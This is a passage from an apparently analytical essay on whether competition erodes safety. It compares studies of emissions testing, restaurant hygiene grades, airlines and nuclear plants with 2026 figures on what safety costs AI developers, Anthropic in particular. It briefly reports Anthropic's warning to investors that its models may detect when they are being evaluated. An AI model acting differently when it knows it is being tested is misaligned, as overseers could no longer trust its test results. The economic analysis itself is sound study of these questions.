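Mutual monitoring has the best support among the conditions for restraint. The fruit pickers held back for one another only when they could see one another, and they were doing their ordinary jobs for real pay. This should carry over to companies fairly well, because it doesn't depend on affection between rivals. It also suggests that inspection does more than catch cheats, since without it developers may never begin to hold back, even if each would gain if they all did.

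There is less evidence about group size and stability. The 14 men at Hawthorne shared a room for months, but nobody compared them with a larger group or one whose members kept changing. Only a few developers compete at the frontier, which may help them keep track of one another. But each is a large organisation whose managers answer to investors, and a chief executive who wanted to hold back could lose the job to someone who didn't.

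Sanctions are even harder to transfer. The men at Hawthorne could punish a coworker with a punch on the arm, at almost no loss to themselves and without damaging the telephone equipment. In the AI race, players could punish an unsafe rival only by taking more risk themselves, and their tendency to copy unsafe choices suggests that this response could spread quickly. Developers that want to discipline a rival would need a penalty that does not reduce safety, and present attempts at joint restraint are partly meant to provide one.

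The effect of outside bids depends on what a company is holding back. If it hides an ability that customers value, the experiment by Charness and colleagues suggests that competition will lead it to reveal that ability. This applies to a developer with an unusually capable model, because its rivals' customers would pay for access. If the company instead hides how cheaply the whole industry could operate, Roy's machine-shop study suggests that a better outside offer gives it less protection. Competition is therefore likely to be harder on a developer that withholds a strong model than on one that hides falling costs.

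None of these groups held back to benefit outsiders. The pickers protected one another's pay and effort at the farm's expense, until the farm changed the scheme. Like the farm, AI customers who lose from a delay have an interest in ending it, and they can do so by buying from another developer. People harmed by an unsafe model may not have that option, and no workplace study or experiment described here tests whether competitors would hold back to protect people in that position.

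## What other industries show about safety under competition

Vehicle emissions testing is close to the missing case, because the test protects people other than the garage and its customer. Economists have also measured safety in restaurants, airlines and nuclear power, where the harm falls on different people and competition has had different effects.

### Garages whose customers want to pass

In New York State, private garages test cars for faults that raise emissions. Owners want their cars to pass, but everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. The state fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't win customers by charging less, but it can win them by passing cars that should fail. A test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the market in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Those customers' repair work is worth far more than the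 fee. The paper cites an estimate of over $2,200 a year to service and repair one popular model, about half of which is gross margin. It also found that owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival raised the pass rate, which averaged 93%, by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, and the first rival had about three times this effect. An increase of 0.07 points means that about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passes instead.

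This increase seems to come from garages cheating to keep customers, rather than from garages clustering where people look after their cars better. Bennett and colleagues found no increase at stations that test only their owner's fleet and so have no customers to lose. For cars built from 2001 onwards, for which the rules make it harder to cheat by erasing stored fault codes, they found almost none, compared with about 0.25 points per rival for older cars. Rivals also had no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

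Garages in their first year responded most to competition. Their pass rate rose by 0.29 points with each rival, compared with 0.07 at established garages, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead a race to the bottom. I think their estimates support a milder conclusion. With no rival nearby, a new garage's pass rate was about 1 point lower than an established garage's, so it would need five rivals to become the more lenient of the two, and the average garage had 1.6.

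The effects in New York are small, perhaps because most garages there already had competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area and about half the areas have only one. In 13 areas, the government held tenders to add a competitor. The paper uses 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to follow the same cars and firms before and after the new firm arrived. At existing firms, the chance of passing the combined emissions and safety inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The chance of passing the emissions test alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so these firms turned away about half as many polluting cars as before.

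The rise was steepest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. It also began at least two quarters before the new firm opened, which suggests that the existing firm was already building a reputation for easy passes. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms already compete, they found almost no effect. Studying a market that already has several firms can therefore miss most of the effect of competition.

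Two stations that share a fixed number of drivers would earn more if both were honest, because cheating wins them no extra drivers in total and they could lose their licences. They cheat anyway, much like the developers who skip a safety measure when the hazard is shared. Regulators had also been monitoring the stations. New York revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 in 2010, and Barahona and colleagues describe enforcement in Chile as intensive.

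The damage to outsiders is harder to establish. Barahona and colleagues report that air pollution rose by about 20% in areas that gained a competitor. But the government usually added competitors because the number of cars had grown, and the extra cars could also explain the rise in pollution. They found no effect on road accidents, although pass rates for safety checks rose too. They suggest this may be because drivers notice faulty brakes and repair them even if the car has passed its inspection. Drivers have no such reason to repair a fault that harms only other people.

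### A grade in the restaurant window

Restaurant customers care about the harm from poor hygiene because it falls on them, but until 1998 diners in Los Angeles County could not easily see the results of hygiene inspections. In January of that year the county began issuing a card after each inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Restaurants received their first cards at different times, and cities in the county made display compulsory on different dates. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences in timing to study 13,544 restaurants.

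Requiring restaurants to display hygiene grade cards raised the average inspection score by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors scored. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so moving from a B to an A was worth roughly $13,000 a year in revenue. Competition now favoured restaurants that paid for a cleaner kitchen, provided it cost less than the profit on those extra sales.

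Some of the higher scores probably didn't reflect better hygiene. After the cards appeared, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie think inspectors most likely overlooked a violation to keep a restaurant from getting a B. They therefore checked health outcomes, and reported that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

That result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added reported illnesses. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994, and cases were already falling before the cards arrived. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California, none of which had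 changed its grading at the time, and found much the same apparent effect. In Orange County the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice as fast as in Los Angeles. Contamination at one large egg farm seems to have been the main cause of the outbreak, and egg producers had tightened their procedures in response.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread to neighbouring counties. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) thought this implausible for a region of 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months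 to reach more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the supposed effect appeared at full strength within the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak is the better explanation, so the cards are not good evidence that visible grades make people healthier.

The findings on scores and revenue still stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a later study in San Francisco, supports the finding that diners respond to hygiene scores. When the review site Yelp posted the scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. Voluntary disclosure is less reliable. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that when Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to disclose a grade, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online. In theory, even mediocre sellers should reveal their quality.

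### Airlines under financial pressure

A firm may also neglect safety because it is short of money, even without pressure from customers. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose used records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly the smaller ones. Passengers bear most of the harm from a crash, but they can hardly compare airlines' maintenance when they book, so an airline might spend less on maintenance for some time without losing customers.

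Rose compared airlines by their profits, not by how many rivals they had. Competition may have lowered some airlines' profits, but so may a recession or bad management, and bad management could also cause accidents. Other researchers disagree about the pattern. Devra Golbe had found no significant link between profits and safety in *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986). Peter Madsen later argued in *Perils and Profits* (2013) that accidents and incidents are most common at airlines close to their profit targets, where a small saving might determine whether they meet them. If Madsen is right, financial pressure can affect safety even at firms that aren't near bankruptcy.

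Competition did not make American flying more dangerous overall. The government stopped controlling fares and routes after 1978, and the accident rate of the large airlines continued to fall. But the government kept its safety rules, and aircraft and air traffic control were improving. The airline evidence is therefore a reason to worry about weak firms in a competitive industry, but it does little to show whether a careful airline loses out to its rivals.

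### Nuclear plants that lose money when they stop

From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Under the old system, regulators set a utility's prices to cover its approved costs, so a long shutdown did limited damage to its profits. The new owners earned money only from the electricity they sold. At $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses $960,000 in sales.

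Critics feared that companies buying nuclear plants from utilities would neglect safety to keep the reactors running. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared safety measures at plants before and after they were sold with those at plants that utilities kept. She found no sign that safety had deteriorated, and some measures improved. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that the sales and the accompanying mergers also raised output by about 10%, mainly because shutdowns became shorter.

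A plausible reason is that many of the faults that endanger the public also stop the reactor, so an owner that prevents a pump from failing protects both its revenue and the neighbours. But many of the buyers already ran several reactors, so experience may explain part of the improvement. Federal inspectors also supervised every plant, whoever owned it. None of the plants had a major accident, so Hausman could measure only smaller failures and warning signs.

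The same incentive works against safety when the precaution is a shutdown. In late 2001 the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio persuaded the regulator to let the plant keep running for about six weeks after the regulator's preferred inspection date. When the reactor was shut down, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of its lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The regulator's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had largely driven the delay.

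### How the four cases compare

| Case | Who bears the harm | Can buyers see safety? | Are stoppages costly to the owner? | What competition did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the exhaust | They see the result and want a pass | Only if the garage loses its licence, which is rare | Made tests more lenient, most sharply when a monopoly ended |
| Restaurants with grade cards | Diners | Yes, through the card | Yes, if inspectors close the kitchen | Rewarded higher grades; the effect on illness is unproven |
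| Airlines | Passengers, crew and the airline | Hardly, because crashes are rare | Yes, when aircraft stay on the ground | Not tested directly; less profitable airlines had more accidents |
| Nuclear plants after sale | Neighbours, workers and the owner | No, and they buy only electricity | Very | Raised output with no measured loss of safety |

The emissions row is the closest comparison for frontier AI safeguards against misuse, which mostly protect people other than the customer. It also applies to outside safety testing if developers choose and pay their own testers, because a strict tester could lose clients to a lenient one. Barahona and colleagues propose that the government assign each driver to a testing station or give each area to a single firm. For AI, the first option would mean assigning testers to developers.

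A monopoly over AI would not give a developer the same incentives as a Chilean testing station with no rival. The station gains almost nothing by passing a dirty car, so it has little reason to be dishonest, but an AI developer with no rival would still save money by skipping a precaution that protects only outsiders.

The restaurant row resembles the errors that a business customer can measure, such as false answers from a travel chatbot. A trusted grade might help careful developers there, but developers would aim for the grade. Los Angeles restaurants gained nothing by scoring 95 instead of 90. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder) reports that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A developer could likewise train a model to pass a known safety test without making it much safer in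 use.

Nuclear power is a useful comparison where a safety failure would also interrupt the developer's service, as a serious security breach might. But a model that helps someone plan an attack can keep earning revenue from other users. Like Davis-Besse's owner, a developer also loses sales if it has to withdraw a model for inspection. The airline row may apply to developers that are short of cash, but reported profit would be a poor way to identify them, because investors can fund a loss-making developer for years.

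All four comparisons are weakest for catastrophes. Restaurants in Los Angeles County sent at most a few hundred people a year to hospital with food-borne illness, and researchers still could not agree on whether a 20% fall had occurred. If 350 cases a year arose independently, chance would usually move the total by about 19, so a 20% fall, or 70 cases, would stand out. But cases come in outbreaks, a few of which account for most admissions, so Ho and colleagues concluded that sound methods lacked the statistical power to detect even large effects.

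There is far less data for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe than the risk of a nuclear accident. If five developers each operated for three years without a catastrophe, those 15 developer-years would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual risk as high as 18% for each developer. A hundred reactors running for 20 years without a major accident would lower that limit to about 0.15%. Nuclear regulators can also learn from small failures, because engineers know many of the steps by which a broken pump could lead to a meltdown. Nobody has a comparably tested account of which minor AI incidents would precede a disaster.

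AI products also change too quickly for a long record to form. A reactor runs for decades, and an inspector who returns to a restaurant after six months usually finds the same kitchen. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced its leading model with one that can do more and fails in different ways. Buyers could judge the developer's general habits instead, but a good record with weaker models may not carry over to a model capable of much greater harm.

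## What safety costs AI developers and what buyers reward

Economists could study garages and restaurants because governments kept records of thousands of inspections. There is far less data on AI developers, and few publish what they spend on safety. Anthropic is the best source of figures because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Rough estimates based on those accounts suggest that safety costs a leading developer much more in lost time and lost customers than in testing.

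### Safety's share of computing power

Anthropic's figure of about 6% is the share of its research computing that went to safety in one sample week of July 2026. It excludes salaries and the computing used to serve customers. Wang and Soni report that the draft prospectus did not say how much the company spends on safety research. The sample week may also be unrepresentative, because a large training run can change the proportions.

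Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on the cost of its safety work. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion. If all of it had gone on research, and 6% of that research was on safety, the safety work would have cost $1.1 billion, or 3.4% of the company's revenue of $33.24 billion. If only half had gone on research, the share would be 1.7%.

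The safety work also uses processors that could have made the next model more capable. Moving all of Anthropic's safety computing to its other research would give that research about 6.4% more computing power. But the company's spending on computing was growing more than fourfold a year, a rate that adds 6.4% in just over two weeks, so by this measure the safety work delays Anthropic by about that long.

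The estimate assumes only computing power limits research, so it leaves out the time of scarce specialists. It also assumes none of the safety work helps sell the product, although some of it probably does. If every rival spent the same share on safety, each would be delayed by about two weeks and none would fall behind as a result.

Figures from other developers are hard to compare with Anthropic's. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received that amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as OpenAI's computing power grew, because 20% of the original amount is 2% of a total ten times as large.

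### Tests and filters

Testing a model costs little compared with training it. One 2024 estimate put testing at about 0.12% of the cost of training, or $1.2 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Tests have since become longer, because developers need to see what a model does when it works alone for hours. If a developer set a model 500 long tasks, ran each one ten times and paid $100 a run, the total would be $500,000. By comparison, Anthropic spent an average of about $480 million a week on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Specialists to design the tests and read the results would cost more, but still little compared with that spending.

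Cheap tests may not establish whether a model is safe. Anthropic told investors that its models may detect when it is evaluating them, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (quoted in Wang and Soni). A developer that cannot trust a good result may have to devise other tests and wait for their results, and this delay is often the main burden of testing.

Safety filters have a continuing cost. Anthropic screens some conversations with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Its researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that one version added 23.7% to the computing cost of running a model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reported an extra computing cost of about 1% and a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. For a developer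 that spends half its revenue on running its models, the older filter would cost nearly 12% of revenue and the newer one about 0.5%.

This is a large fall in the safety tax within a year, though the figures come from the developer that built the filters. An average refusal rate also doesn't show which customers are refused. A law firm may never be refused, while a company paid to find weaknesses in computer networks may be refused every day. If all the refusals fell on the 1% of traffic that looks most like an attack, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those requests were refused. Customers like these have the strongest reason to try a rival.

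### The price of a two-week delay

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express, or about $1.29 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it two weeks late would cost Anthropic about $0.26 billion in revenue. The 10% is an assumption, so the table also shows other values.

| Extra revenue from the new model (assumed) | Two weeks late | Four weeks late | Seven weeks late |
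|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.13 billion | $0.26 billion | $0.45 billion |
| 10% | $0.26 billion | $0.52 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 20% | $0.52 billion | $1.03 billion | $1.81 billion |
| 30% | $0.77 billion | $1.55 billion | $2.71 billion |

Even the smallest of these losses is about a hundred times the $1.2 million that testing might cost. Much of the lost revenue would also be lost profit. NDTV Profit reports that most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, while many of the company's infrastructure costs are fixed.

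Only part of the loss is a competitive penalty. Suppose six of the ten percentage points would come from rivals' customers and four from customers who would otherwise have spent nothing extra. If every developer waited two weeks, Anthropic would still forgo the four points, worth about $103 million. The other $155 million is the penalty for waiting when rivals don't. Nobody has published the actual split, and it probably differs between models.

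Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index of capability, found that the leader on its index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. If a rival's next release date is fixed, a two-week delay therefore shortens a typical lead by more than a quarter. A seven-week delay eliminates it, so the last column of the table shows roughly what a developer would lose by not taking the lead at all.

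These frequent changes also suggest that a developer can recover from a delay, unlike the losers in the race models. Only a handful of developers compete at the frontier, so with 17 changes, some of them must have lost the lead and later regained it. But the index measures capability rather than sales, so a developer could recover its position without recovering its customers.

A lasting loss of customers would soon cost more than the delay. If a two-week delay permanently moved 1% of Anthropic's revenue to a rival, the company would lose about $13 million a week. After 20 weeks the total would equal the $0.26 billion lost to the delay itself, and after a year it would reach $0.67 billion.

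Losing one large customer could cost a developer as much as withholding a model. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) puts the more recent share at about a fifth. If the two customers spend equal amounts, losing one would cost Anthropic about $130 million a week at third-quarter rates, the same as withholding a model that adds 10% to revenue. A developer in this position has to consider how particular buyers would respond to a safety measure, as well as how the average buyer would.

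### A safeguard that customers resisted

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days so that it could detect new kinds of cyberattack. The precaution protects people other than the buyer, and many businesses were used to suppliers that kept none of their data. According to the Bloomberg journalist Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

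The words in brackets describe a competitive penalty. Customers might dislike the rule whatever other developers did, but they could avoid it only if a rival sold a comparable model without it, as OpenAI did. Metz reports that OpenAI lets eligible customers of its most advanced models choose to have nothing stored, and that it is testing a system that would hide their conversations even while a model is processing them.

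Customers complained on social media, and Anthropic changed the rule within about six months. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers can now keep the conversations on their own servers but must still store them for 30 days. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data, in 15-minute sessions, for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but only the customer can read the conversation and decide how to respond.

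Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including investment banks and law firms, and expects the extra storage to cost them very little. The new system keeps much of the protection when a thief takes over a customer's account, since the customer wants to stop the thief. It offers less when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic would know that its software had found something suspicious but could not read the evidence. Competition therefore seems to have led Anthropic to choose a precaution that is cheaper for buyers but probably protects everyone else somewhat less.

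It is much harder to estimate how many sales were lost because of the original rule. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, the first full quarter under the rule. But thezvi also blames the slowdown on unpopular models and a strong rival, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

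The size of the shortfall also depends on how much revenue would otherwise have grown. Revenue in the first quarter was $4.7 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic AI Firm Builds Case For IPO* (2026), and it rose to $11.56 billion in the second. If it had risen by the same amount again, third-quarter revenue would have been $18.4 billion, about $1.5 billion more than it was. If it had risen by the same percentage again, it would have been $28.2 billion, or $11.2 billion more. Few companies of that size could grow by 144% in two successive quarters, so the smaller shortfall is the more sensible starting point. The rule accounts for only some unknown part of it.

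Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total. This doesn't establish that they all stayed, because higher spending by some customers can offset the loss of others. If ten customers each spend $1, then one leaves and the other nine each increase their spending to $10, the total rises from $10 to $90, and retention is still 900%. A developer growing this fast could therefore lose a tenth of its customers over a safety measure without it being apparent from this figure.

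Anthropic could estimate the loss better from its own records. Some customers did not let suppliers store any of their data, and others did not mind. If the first group's spending on Fable grew more slowly than the second's from June, and caught up after November, the difference would be a fair measure of what the rule cost. The company would need to compare customers of similar size in similar industries, because banks and law firms may differ from other buyers in ways unrelated to data storage.

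### Whether businesses pay for safety

In a poll by Anthropic, 44% of Americans chose prioritising safety over growth as one of the best ways to make AI benefit humanity, and 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm. Respondents gave up nothing by choosing these answers, and Anthropic, which markets itself as careful, had an interest in the result. The poll is better evidence of which laws voters might support than of which model a business will buy.

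The dispute over stored data is better evidence because customers had something to lose. Businesses objected to a measure that reduced the danger to strangers but exposed their own secrets. They cared about security, since keeping conversations away from a supplier is itself a security measure, but they wanted it for themselves. This fits the models of markets in which buyers pay for safety.

Anthropic's growth is weaker evidence that buyers reward safety. Financial Express reports that the number of customers who spent at least $100,000 over 12 months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, so a developer known for caution can attract many businesses. But the Los Angeles Times links the growth to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Similarly, thezvi expects a stronger fourth quarter because Anthropic's new model, Opus 5.5, is the best available. If these explanations are right, customers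 buy the most capable model and accept its safeguards as long as they aren't too inconvenient.

Switching costs can protect a careful developer for a while. A mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns shares in Anthropic, found that 11% of businesses had changed their AI supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. The survey predates the products that now bring in most of the revenue. If the pattern still holds, a developer would lose few existing customers over a delay of a few weeks. Switching costs would do less to protect its share of new spending, which made up most of the market's growth at Anthropic's recent pace.

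### What insurers will cover

Safer models could save buyers money on insurance. Suppose an insurer charges a business $50,000 a year to cover mistakes by a less safe model and $30,000 for a safer one. The business would then pay up to $20,000 a year more for the safer model. If it spends $1 million a year on AI, that is 2% more, compared with the 10% that the lone adopter needed in the example of two developers. A discount of this size would help a developer pay for cheap precautions but would not cover expensive ones.

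Many insurers, by contrast, have moved towards excluding harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators to let them exclude such harm, although AIG said it had no plans to exclude it at that time.

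An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the business that uses the model, which gives it a reason to choose a reliable one. But it also removes an insurer that might have compared models and set premiums accordingly. A small business is unlikely to compare models itself and may simply hope that nothing goes wrong.

In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than the buyer had reason to expect. The insurer has to assess the tool first, so a reliable tool is easier to insure. This works for frequent, countable mistakes, such as a chatbot's wrong answers.

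Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Insurers have no past losses from which to calculate a price, and a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The victims of a large attack may have no contract with the developer or its customers, and would then have to sue. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors of lawsuits over harm from its models. For now, an insurer's discount is more likely to reward a careful developer for accuracy than for preventing a disaster.

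### Whether a late seller still sells out

If computing power is scarce, the $0.26 billion in the table is too high. A developer that already sells all it can supply cannot serve 10% more customers, so a better model only lets it charge more or serve the same customers more efficiently.

The evidence on whether computing power is scarce is mixed. Digitec expects the amount Anthropic has bought to limit its growth eventually, and thezvi thinks the company will need more than it has ordered. Both views suggest strong demand, but neither shows that Anthropic was turning customers away in the third quarter or that its rivals had no spare capacity.

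Anthropic has also ordered so much computing capacity that unsold capacity could become the greater danger. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and Digitec reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months. That $70 billion is about $1.35 billion a week, slightly more than the company's weekly revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic therefore needs its sales to keep growing, and a late model could leave it paying for idle processors.

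NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned investors that some of its cloud providers sell competing AI models and could favour those models when allocating computing power. If capacity ran short, a provider could reserve it for its own model and take customers from a developer that was running late, so scarcity protects a careful developer only if it has secured its own computing power.

### What Anthropic told investors

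In its list of risks for investors, Anthropic described the costs of both too little caution and too much. On too little, it warned that it might discover a model's abilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted by The New Republic. According to NDTV Profit, the company regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will judge correctly. A delay that prevents a withdrawal can pay for itself. If a withdrawal would cost $3 billion in lost sales and repairs, two weeks of extra testing at $0.26 billion would be worthwhile, counting only the company's own costs, if it lowered the chance of a withdrawal by about 9 percentage points.

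Anthropic's draft filing describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to Wang and Soni. Thezvi reports that the company's main plan is to have its models do increasingly more of the work of building their successors, and that Anthropic claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Boston 25 News reports that the company also warned that such progress could outpace its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Anthropic thus told investors that moving too slowly or too quickly on this research could endanger its business.

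The filing does not quantify either danger. In thezvi's view, Anthropic also played down how much it was willing to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company. If so, the prospectus may understate the company's planned restraint and what that restraint would cost shareholders.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was less guarded when the shares began trading. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Four days later the company changed its data rule, which shows that business pressure can affect the form a safeguard takes. The change doesn't directly contradict his promise, since the company kept the 30-day requirement and had been working on the new system since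 at least August.

Investors were willing to buy shares in Anthropic, which sold them at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97 on the first day, even though American share indexes had fallen to their lowest in seven months. By the following Monday morning they were down to $86.87, according to Metz. A careful developer can evidently raise a great deal of money, but investors may have bought the shares for the company's growth and accepted its caution as a drawback.

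Share prices also swing too widely to be used to measure the cost of an ordinary delay. The fall from $97 to $86.87 took roughly $180 billion off the company's value, about 700 times the $0.26 billion in the example. Investors would react much more strongly if they took a delay as a sign that Anthropic was losing its place at the frontier. A lasting fall of 1% in the company's expected profits would lower a value of $1.5 trillion by about $15 billion. Analysts cited by Wang and Soni doubt that any leading developer would slow down, because one release can change what investors think a company is worth.

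Anthropic is better placed than most to ignore such a fall. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Digitec, and expected another $79 billion from the sale of shares. According to Anthropic's registration statement, a company owned by its founders also holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders who think a delay has gone on too long can sell their shares but cannot outvote the founders.

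## Pauses, withheld models and a dropped pledge in 2026

Estimates of what a delay costs depend on guesses about how much revenue the late model would have earned. In 2026 several developers paused training or held a model back, and in June a government order took Anthropic's newest models off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic had already changed its rules in February because it expected that pausing when its competitors did not would one day cost too much.

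### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did, although a footnote added in 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without them.

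Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

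This argument is about safety, not profit. It holds only if the developer that pauses is more careful than those that overtake it, and any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. It also assumes that rivals would not slow down in response, but in Gan's model they slow down a little.

Anthropic had not measured any such loss, and it concedes in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had put in place its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons alone and at reasonable cost. But it expected later safeguards to be much harder. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody can yet meet the security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers.

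The post also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and the American government had become less interested in regulation. Competition was one of several stated reasons, and a company that wants to loosen a rule has a motive to blame its competitors.

Anthropic has replaced its old promise with a promise to delay in two situations. Both involve models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

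- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The competitive penalty is small in both situations, because customers have no equally good model to move to in the first and rivals are bearing similar costs in the second. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the penalty would be largest. A revision in April added that Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances, and the July version states that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

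Both promises also depend on knowing what happens inside other companies. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The fruit pickers had the same difficulty when tall plants hid their neighbours, and they stopped holding back.

The change dropped a promise about future models. Anthropic weakened none of its existing safeguards, according to the research group GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Customers did not visibly object. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $14 billion in February, according to the investors' newsletter Augment Pulse, and Fortune (2026) reported $47 billion in May. Much of that growth came from programming tools, and few businesses would choose a supplier for its promises about models that don't exist yet.

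The old promise had some influence on rivals. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version of its own. Neither company had to stop training to publish a framework, so a developer that acts alone can evidently set an example when it is easy to follow.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Other developers had made their safety rules depend on what rivals did before Anthropic did so on this scale. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

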